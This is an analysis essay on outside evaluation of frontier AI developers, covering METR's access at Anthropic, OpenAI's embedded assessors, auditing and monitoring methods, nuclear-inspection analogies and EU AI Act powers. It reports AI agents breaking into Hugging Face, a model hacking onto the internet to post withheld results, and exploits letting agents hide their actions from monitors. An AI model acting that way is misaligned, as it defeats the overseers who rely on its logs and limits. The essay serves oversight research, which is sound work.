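Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic was also encouraging its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. That encouragement may matter more than the hardware, because employees who are unsure whether they can talk to an outsider usually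 say nothing.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, and METR could do most of its work without that information. Excluding architecture is harder to defend, because a change in how a model is built might affect whether people can still read its reasoning. An evaluator who can't study the change would have to rely on Anthropic's account of it or look for its effects in the model's behaviour.

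Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may say publicly that it disagrees with one, without revealing what Anthropic removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of architecture as examples of what Anthropic can redact. METR isn't supposed to see these things, but people who work in an office for months will come across some of them by accident.

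METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Work and access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators may publicly challenge redactions | None named in October |
| Highest | Close to an employee's access | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

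SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by deciding whether to expand SecureBio's access and freedom to publish before it reads the findings.

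Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. METR was therefore the first evaluator to get anything like what Amodei had promised, although Anthropic had named Accenture first. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face.

The agreement with METR meets several of Charnock and colleagues' recommendations, notably on parity with internal risk teams and on redactions. But the announcement is mostly Anthropic's favorable account of its own conduct, and METR's published work will be a better test of the agreement.

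METR's November study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is only a partial test of the new terms, because most of the work took place before the announcement. Anthropic removed details because they were commercially sensitive, which seems a broader category than customer data, privileged information and architecture. But the news stories give those three as examples, so the full list of permitted redactions may be longer. METR was able to tell readers that some of the missing findings had mattered to its conclusions, as the right to discuss redactions is meant to allow.

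### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover, among other things, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor's access depends on what its evaluation requires.

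| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | Models and training runs, studied with Goodfire's own software | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
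| METR | Did the largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? Do its monitors work? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's own alignment tests good enough? | A handful of models with their chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | One report, without results on internal-only models |

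Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the four claims they will test, which Apollo believes any developer must be able to make with confidence. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model has never attempted it during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal any attempt.

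To check the claim about training, Apollo can look at the code, the datasets, and records of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good results. The records include the model's reasoning and rewards, so Apollo may be able to see that a model got a high reward for something it had hidden. An outsider with only the finished model would have to guess.

The claim about internal use is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that something never happened. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. If the agreed period is March to May, Apollo might correctly find no subversion, but readers would still know nothing about June. OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose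 intellectual property. It agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell when the company has broken that promise, since unfavourable data can easily contain trade secrets as well.

Apollo's terms for conversations with OpenAI employees are unusually strict. OpenAI selects the employees, although Apollo may suggest candidates. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can report the gap if it appears in the logs. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. The rule addresses a reasonable concern, since the engineer may be wrong. But it makes testimony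 hardest to publish when an event left no record, which is when testimony is most useful.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its staff will monitor training runs, help to debug them and work on alignment. The main readers of its findings are OpenAI's own researchers. This work may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

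METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and change direction, but only within that run and agreed limits on access. In the second, it will test OpenAI's monitors. The two sides had only a preliminary agreement on this assessment, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that its scope was still under discussion.

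Choosing the largest run is a better rule than letting the company pick, because METR can partly check a run's size. A smaller run could still be more dangerous, for instance if OpenAI used it to train agents to hack.

The non-profit research lab **Transluce** gives the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks of access from early December, including to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report every request and whether OpenAI agreed. This rule is easy to follow and useful, because if OpenAI refuses to share a log, readers at least learn that the log exists.

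But Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models. The public therefore can't learn what its evaluators find about these models, even though Apollo's argument for embedding began with the danger they pose. The unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that has authority over the company. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee.

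With a December start for Transluce and a four-month stay for Apollo, their reports will probably not appear before 2027.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI signed these agreements and thinks it chose credible partners, but he argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside assessment. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may well satisfy the accord, but finds it telling that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not the pledge.

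The best evidence for his view comes from Transluce, one of the assessors, which writes that its access is "not comparable to" the employee-level or employee-like kind. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly complains that only two of the four assessors really seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive.

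Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's alignment assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI wrote the footnote itself.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for the safety claims under assessment.

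Ahmad may well be right about the depth of the access, since few outsiders have been able to read the reasoning and rewards from a frontier developer's training runs. But an employee studying whether models were deceiving the company wouldn't need permission to talk to a colleague, and she could follow a suspicion from one training run into another. By that measure, Mowshowitz is right about this first phase. OpenAI can still keep the pledge later. It and Transluce have agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

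Three safety employees fired by OpenAI later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's tweet "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

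### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI both decide which organisations to let in. OpenAI also approves individual evaluators, at least those from Transluce, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company that hosts outsiders near its most valuable secrets needs some screening, but it could reject a well-known critic and give "security" as the reason.

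In Gujarat, random assignment was one of the changes that together made auditors more honest. It would be hard to copy here because qualified evaluators are so few and several already have relationships with these companies. It would be easier for evaluators to publish how many of their proposed staff a company turned down, as Transluce plans to do with access requests.

The groups chosen so far are not obviously friendly to the companies. METR had publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate before Anthropic gave it better access than anyone else. This is some evidence that companies don't pick only evaluators who will praise them, but it can't show which groups they avoided.

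Accenture is a harder case because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership from December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators, reported by Tom's Guide, opposes such ties and says a firm embedded at a developer should do no other major business with it. In a hypothetical case, a firm that earned $1 million from an assessment and $50 million from selling the same developer's products to its clients would have a strong reason to avoid a finding that upset the developer, even if nobody mentioned the other contract. The letter's rule would remove this conflict, but capping the assessment fee would not.

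The best argument for using a large firm is that it can supply many more people than METR and has other clients who would be unhappy to learn that its assessments were worthless. But concern for their reputation wasn't enough to keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Accenture could do useful engineering work on Anthropic's tests, but readers would have good reason to want another body to confirm any favourable verdict.

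Evaluators can refuse payment from the company, at least for a small project. Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, devices and a temporary workspace. This removes the financial pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's goodwill to get access for the broader assessment in 2027.

### Who controls the report

In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another source said the information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

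The summer placement at OpenAI is an example of strong company control. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, another Reuters story, METR and Redwood Research, the other safety non-profit involved, gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers could not tell whether anything was missing.

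The autumn agreements are better in this respect because METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. These rights make it riskier for a company to remove an embarrassing passage, since the evaluator can warn readers that something important is missing, but they don't recover the evidence itself.

These arrangements work only if evaluators use them. METR was already reluctant to object to redactions in its Frontier Risk Report, and an evaluator who works alongside the people who made the redactions may find it even more awkward to object. A fixed rule would help, such as requiring every report to include a sentence on whether the redactions matter, because nobody would then have to decide whether to raise the subject.

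### Six people against a whole company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomes the access but expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results, and to leave important things unread.

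Anthropic's own search for hacking incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts for review. Six people each reading 200 a day would need about 30 years of working days to finish.

Evaluators can delegate the reading to AI, as Anthropic did, but the results can be unreliable. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

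Random sampling works better for some questions, such as whether staff respond properly to alerts. If each evaluator can check ten alerts a day, a team of six can check 300 at random in a five-day week, which gives them about a 95% chance of catching a mistake that staff make with 1% of alerts. At that rate, the team can examine one procedure quite well in a week, and perhaps a few dozen in a year.

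That isn't the whole company, and Krell is right that the findings will be more informative about the areas the team had time to reach. He suggests watching whether Anthropic hosts more evaluators as its models become more capable. Until then, a report that lists the areas the team didn't examine would be more useful than one that covers everything thinly.

### Growing close to the hosts

Evaluators who work in a company for months will get to know its staff, eat with them, and probably like many of them. Some will hope to work there one day. Even if no one bribes or threatens them, they may start to accept the company's assumptions without noticing, such as that a certain kind of alert is always a false alarm.

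Much of the benefit also comes from this closeness, and an evaluator who kept her distance from employees would learn little more on site than she could from home. Von Arx says that employees help outside researchers see what they are missing.

Companies and evaluators can limit the harm without giving up the benefit. They can rotate staff, for example, so that newcomers regularly ask about things their predecessors had stopped noticing. Rotation isn't enough by itself, since Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite a three-year limit on working with each plant. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts to protect trade secrets, and these would also make a job at the host company less tempting. OpenAI's protocols include such periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

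It would also help if a colleague who has never worked in the building read the evidence and tried to reach the opposite conclusion. She wouldn't know the engineers, so an argument that depended on trusting them would probably convince her less. Under most of these agreements, however, the evaluators can take only some of the evidence off site, so the rules that protect the company's secrets also make it harder for anyone else to check the evaluators' judgement.

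### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners at the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and a process that regulators have refined over decades. Bank examiners and the evaluators at Anthropic also differ in legal power, which matters more than the difference in numbers.

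American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors don't need permission from the companies they inspect. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, an examiner can investigate all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. At nuclear plants, 10 C.F.R. § 50.70 requires the operator to give resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The operator can't remove an inspector because it dislikes her findings. The rule also forbids staff to announce that an inspector has arrived, unless she asks them to.

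Anthropic offered METR its office space and similar access, and can presumably withdraw them. METR has some protection because ending the arrangement after a critical report would look bad. That protection is weakest when a company has the most to hide, because the company may then prefer brief bad publicity to what the evaluators would find.

A bank examiner also works for a regulator that can order the bank to make changes. METR can tell Anthropic and then the public about a serious fault, but it can't make anyone fix it. METR's one advantage is that it can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, whereas bank examination reports are generally confidential.

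The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities in countries whose governments have agreed to inspections, but once a government has signed, it can't cancel a visit just because it is inconvenient. A developer could bind itself in a similar way by signing a contract that lets evaluators finish and publish their current assessment even if the company ends the arrangement.

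## Continuous monitoring and unannounced inspection

A contract of that kind would keep evaluators in the building, but they would still miss much of what happens there. An engineer can switch off a filter overnight and switch it back on before anyone arrives. To catch this, an auditor needs continuous monitoring software or the right to inspect without notice.

### How often to look

How often an auditor should check something depends on how fast it can change. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review once or twice a year for whatever changes slowly, such as safety culture, security and the rules on who can stop a release. Training runs, releases and incidents are discrete events, so each can trigger its own review. Filter settings and the way a model answers customers can change at any time, so the paper recommends automated monitoring that logs every change and raises an alert when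 the system leaves the range the auditor approved.

Unannounced inspection suits things that change quickly but that software can't easily detect, such as whether reviewers read the alerts they receive, or whether the servers in a room match the inventory. The paper lists regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4, its highest level of assurance. That seems later than necessary, because a surprise visit needs none of the new cryptography that makes the rest of AAL-4 difficult.

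Most outside reviews of frontier developers still happen periodically or after an incident. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered events up to mid-March 2026, and its second assessment started with August. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, between the two. A periodic reviewer can use July's logs in August to explain the attack, but not to prevent it.

An auditor can also specify what would make her findings out of date. Under the "live certification" that Brundage and colleagues propose, she lists the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, she flags or downgrades the finding until she has reassessed it. Aviation has a similar rule, under which a firm must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

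Findings about AI would expire much faster. Suppose each of the three conditions independently has a 5% chance of changing in any week. The chance that none has changed is 0.95^12, or 54%, after four weeks and 0.95^39, or about 14%, after 13 weeks. If every small change cancelled the finding, the company would seldom have a valid one. The auditor therefore has to decide which changes matter, and the field has no agreed threshold yet. She also has to know about the changes. The paper recommends that companies announce them in advance, but a company that failed to report a change, by accident or on purpose, would keep its certificate.

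### What an auditor could watch

| What she watches | Curation it could expose | What she still has to trust | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model versions | A special version for auditors | That the company doesn't recognise her accounts | Works today |
| Safeguard settings | Strict filters only during audits | That the feed covers every server | Needs only ordinary software, but no developer is known to offer it |
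| Internal deployments | Models or tools missing from the company's list | The company's own traffic records | Companies do it themselves; outsiders have briefly tested two of them |
| Compute accounting | Undisclosed training runs | The inventory of chips and the labels on jobs | Mostly a proposal |
| Tamper-evident logs | Records that someone changed or deleted later | That the entries were true in the first place | Familiar technique; company-wide use is a proposal |
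| Hardware attestation | Software that differs from what she audited | The chip maker, and that no chips are missing | Small trials |

If the model is public, an auditor can save some answers on the day of the audit and compare them with new ones every day. If she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in each comparison, a model that never changes will set off about 18 alarms a year. To expect only one a year, she has to lower that chance to 1 in 365. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in how often the model answers a borderline request then takes about 660 answers from each endpoint instead of 350, which is still practical.

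Auditors can monitor safeguards more easily with access to the developer's internal systems. If an engineer raises a filter's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, so that it blocks less, a read-only feed could send the auditor both values, the time of the change and the account that made it. The auditor would then know whether the filter had been at 0.80 all year or only since Monday. She should still send some test prompts, in case a server ignores the setting.

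Neither method reveals much about internal deployments. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes two cases that OpenAI reported within a week in July, both involving models never released to the public. In one, a model that OpenAI had told to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. An auditor who wanted to watch such models would need an up-to-date record of which ones employees and agents were using and how much of that use the company monitored. She could ask about any codename that appeared in the traffic but not on the company's list of models.

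Compute accounting offers the best chance of finding an undisclosed model, but Brundage and colleagues call it technically challenging. An auditor can't tell from electricity use alone whether a busy chip is serving customers or training a secret model, so the auditor needs some way to check the company's label for each job.

"Proof of training" is one proposed way to check what a company's chips were doing. During a run, the company saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. The auditor later picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training, and checks whether she gets nearly the same next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of its computing power, which is still 50,000 chip-days for a run of 5 million chip-days. If the results match, the chips probably did what the company said and weren't training something else at the time.

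**Tamper-evident logs** rely on fingerprints, short numbers that a program calculates from a record. Each fingerprint depends on the new entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy version might multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the new entry and keep the last two digits. Starting from zero, the entries 12, 7 and 25 give the fingerprints 12, 43 and 54. If someone later changes the 7 to an 8, the final fingerprint becomes 57. An auditor who received 54 at the time will know that somebody has altered the log, even if she has never read it.

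In the toy version, a forger could find other entries that also lead to 54, but with real fingerprints this is practically impossible. The method doesn't ensure that entries are true, or that they are written at all. A log could also record every minute that the monitor is running, so that readers could tell a month with the monitor off from a month without incidents.

**Hardware attestation** extends the fingerprint check of a secure enclave to ordinary operations. Each chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and the auditor compares it with the version she tested. A frontier developer would need this on many thousands of chips. The auditor also needs a complete inventory of chips, because those outside the scheme produce no signed statements. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, since both depend on methods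 like these.

### Automatic air monitors in China

There is good evidence that automation can change what people report. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when Chinese cities automated their air-pollution monitoring under a programme that began in 2014 (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). The central government had depended on local officials for these figures, and the officials had reason to make their cities look clean.

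Cities automated on different days, and the researchers used these dates in 654 regression discontinuity designs, which are tests for a sudden jump at a cutoff, here the day of automation. Apart from the weather, real pollution should be much the same just before and just after that day, so a jump that appears across many cities and dates probably comes from the reporting.

Reported concentrations of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had shown only about 74% of the pollution.

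A new instrument could produce a jump without any dishonesty if it measures differently from the old one. But Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Dirtier cities had more to hide, so the pattern fits deliberate underreporting, although poorer cities may also have had worse equipment. After automation, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, so the old figures had probably led some of them to buy too little protection.

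The same change could matter at an AI company. If employees compile a weekly safety dashboard for the auditor, the people being audited handle the data before she sees it. A direct feed removes that step, but employees can still influence what the instrument measures, just as a local official could spray water near an automatic air monitor.

### How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared material

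The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined continuous monitoring with inspections for decades. A government first declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors then visit, count and weigh the material, and calculate how much is missing:

*missing* = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If inspectors measure 395 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for, but at a plant of this size the gap may only be measurement error. A 1% error in measuring the arrivals is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

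Compute accounting has the same weakness. If a company's records of 9 million chip-days are accurate to within 2%, a secret run of 180,000 chip-days could go undetected because it falls within the margin of error.

The agency therefore supplements the sums with seals on containers and cameras in storage halls. A seal is easy to break, but a broken one shows that someone has opened the container. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody near it, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again.

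All of this concerns material the government has declared. Iraq accepted inspections of its declared facilities in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme, whose scale inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the agency's member states agreed on the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each government can choose to accept. Governments that accept it declare much more, including relevant research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to enter other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They also study satellite photographs and wipe surfaces with cloths to look for traces of undeclared work.

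Physical traces can show that a declaration is incomplete even when every item it lists is genuine. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two more sites in early 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspectors couldn't make it account for the undeclared separation.

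An AI auditor can borrow the general method of comparing a declaration with evidence that the declaring party didn't choose. Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium because they are scarce and have to be manufactured, and the large data centres that house them are visible from space.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so counting the models in a company's storage won't reveal a theft the way measuring the plutonium left in a container can. Software also changes too fast for the nuclear inspection timetable. Moving a centrifuge hall takes months, but an engineer with two hours' notice could restore every filter in the company. A deleted model leaves no physical residue, so the auditor depends on whatever logs somebody kept.

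IAEA inspectors enter under agreements that governments have signed, but no treaty gives anyone a right to enter an AI developer's offices or data centres.

### Cost, secrecy and too many alarms

Most frontier developers could easily pay the several million dollars a year that an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit might cost, though engineers to build the feeds are probably harder to come by. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost, but think auditors may spend the savings on more computing power for their tests. A company could start with the cheap parts, such as a feed of filter settings, long before it can account for every chip.

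Confidentiality is a harder objection, because a permanent flow of data to an outsider gives thieves another target. METR (2026) describes a failed attempt in May to reach its internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR considers this a near miss and has since spent more on security. Auditors can reduce the risk by taking less data away. They can collect fingerprints of a log, which reveal practically nothing about its contents, and run a program on the company's machines that sends out only totals and alarms. They then depend more on those machines, so they would want attestation for the one that runs their program.

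Monitoring also produces more material than people can read. People at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of internal coding agents, according to an analysis by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI described in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026).

Suppose a company's agents complete a million sessions a day, and ten of them are seriously bad. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 are real. A person who has read a hundred false alarms in a row is likely to be less careful with the next one. A second, slower monitor could sort the alarms before a person reads them, and the auditor could check a random sample of those it dismissed.

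### Monitors that the company runs

An outsider who relies on a developer's own monitoring results can get the wrong impression even if the figures are accurate. OpenAI says its monitoring covers around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security. METR and Redwood Research tested the system in the summer. They estimated that it could monitor only 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports. These figures measure different things, so both may be right, but someone who saw only the first would probably not have guessed the second.

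The two groups also found settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, and an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. The Straits Times reports that each group sent only one researcher, and that OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The researchers haven't verified the patches. In March, METR also found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

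Company monitors can get worse without anyone intending it. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that a monitor may keep applying rules written for an old model to a new one that behaves differently from the start. Staff also remove rules that have never caught anything, although such a rule may cover something rare and very dangerous.

An auditor can test a company's monitor without operating it herself by planting harmless imitations of bad behaviour at random times and counting how many it catches. If she plants 30 and the monitor catches them all, she can be about 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of cases like those, because a monitor with a lower catch rate would catch all 30 with a probability below 0.9^30, or about 4%. The test works only if the company can't recognise the imitations and they resemble what a real agent would do.

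She should also measure what happens after an alarm, because an agent can do a lot before someone stops it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

### When the AI can change the record

Continuous monitoring depends on accurate records, and so far the main threat to their accuracy has been the company. Rein, of METR, warns that AI systems could also cover up their actions. He thinks current systems are still fairly bad at this, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. But he wants developers to treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and to protect the systems that record and display its work as critical to security.

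An auditor therefore can't assume that an honest company's logs are reliable. Sending fingerprints to an outsider also helps with this problem, because an agent that takes over the company's log server can't change the copies the outsider already holds. But the agent could try to keep its actions from being logged at all, as the exploit at OpenAI would have allowed.

Monitoring may also become less informative as models change. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the Institute's pre-release tests. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. An auditor who relies mainly on reading a model's reasoning may learn less from it next year, so it would be sensible to record network connections and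 file changes as well.

### Whether any developer has agreed to it

No frontier developer appears to have publicly accepted unannounced visits, or continuous monitoring by an outside body that controls its own feed. METR's staff at Anthropic come closest to a continuous presence, but they work through accounts on the company's systems. According to ITPro, OpenAI has promised its assessors access to monitoring systems. That access could grow into a permanent feed if the company let someone stay connected.

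The White House Accord may lead to more monitoring. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review their compliance. The White House statement, as Reuters reports it, doesn't specify who will control the data the auditor sees, or whether the auditor will monitor all year or visit once, so a company could comply by scheduling one visit a year.

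## What the law lets an outside inspector demand

A law can prevent a company from choosing its own auditor and audit date, but most instruments that deal with frontier AI let the company choose both. The table compares the instruments in place in late 2026 on five questions.

| Instrument | Who picks the auditor? | Who picks the time? | What must the company open? | Who sees the findings? | What if it refuses? |
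|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (models) | The Commission | The Commission, by written decision with a deadline | The model, up to weights, source code and employee-level access | The Commission; no duty to publish | Fine |
| EU AI Act, Article 75a (AI systems) | The AI Office | The AI Office, without notice if it wishes | Premises in the EU, records, the system; staff must answer questions | The AI Office and national authorities | Fine; police can help inspectors enter |
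| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer | "Adequate" access, information and time | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | It must show some other way that it complies with the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, once a year from 2028 | All "materials reasonably necessary" | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Civil penalty |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No audit required | Safety framework and reports, which it publishes | The public and the state | Civil penalty for failing to disclose |
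| White House Accord | The developer | The developer, after hiring an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Left open | A board committee reviews compliance | Nothing enforceable |
| Agreements with AISI and CAISI | The institute does the testing | Negotiated | Whatever the developer agrees to | The institute and the developer; the public sees what they publish | The institute goes without |

### The Commission's power to test models

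Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models, run its own evaluations of general-purpose models on two grounds. The office can check whether a developer complies with the Act if the documents it has already requested don't settle the question. It can also investigate systemic risks, the large-scale risks of the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states.

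The Commission has been able to enforce this power since August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Requests for documents will usually come first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls them the foundation of enforcement and explains that the Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. A company that was asked for all its incident reports and sent only the ten mildest would break the law even if those ten were accurate, but the Commission would have to find out that the others existed before it could fine the company.

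*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure when evaluating it, as well as tools to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The regulation allows more access than METR got at Anthropic, where the architecture was off limits.

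The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. This keeps the developer's staff from reading the questions and adjusting the model or its filters to suit them.

The developer always gets some notice, because the Commission must request access in a written decision that sets a time limit. If the limit were ten days, the company could easily tighten a filter but would struggle to retrain a large model. The Commission's listed powers also don't include entering offices or interviewing staff. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, but the company would presumably choose who speaks for it.

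The Act may leave a bigger gap for models that a developer uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exception covers an unreleased model its engineers use every day. The exception could matter a great deal, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test.

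The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, a standing list, its scientific panel or a procurement procedure. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI, and most people who know how to test a frontier model learned through work of this kind, so the Commission may have to trade experience for a lack of ties to AI providers.

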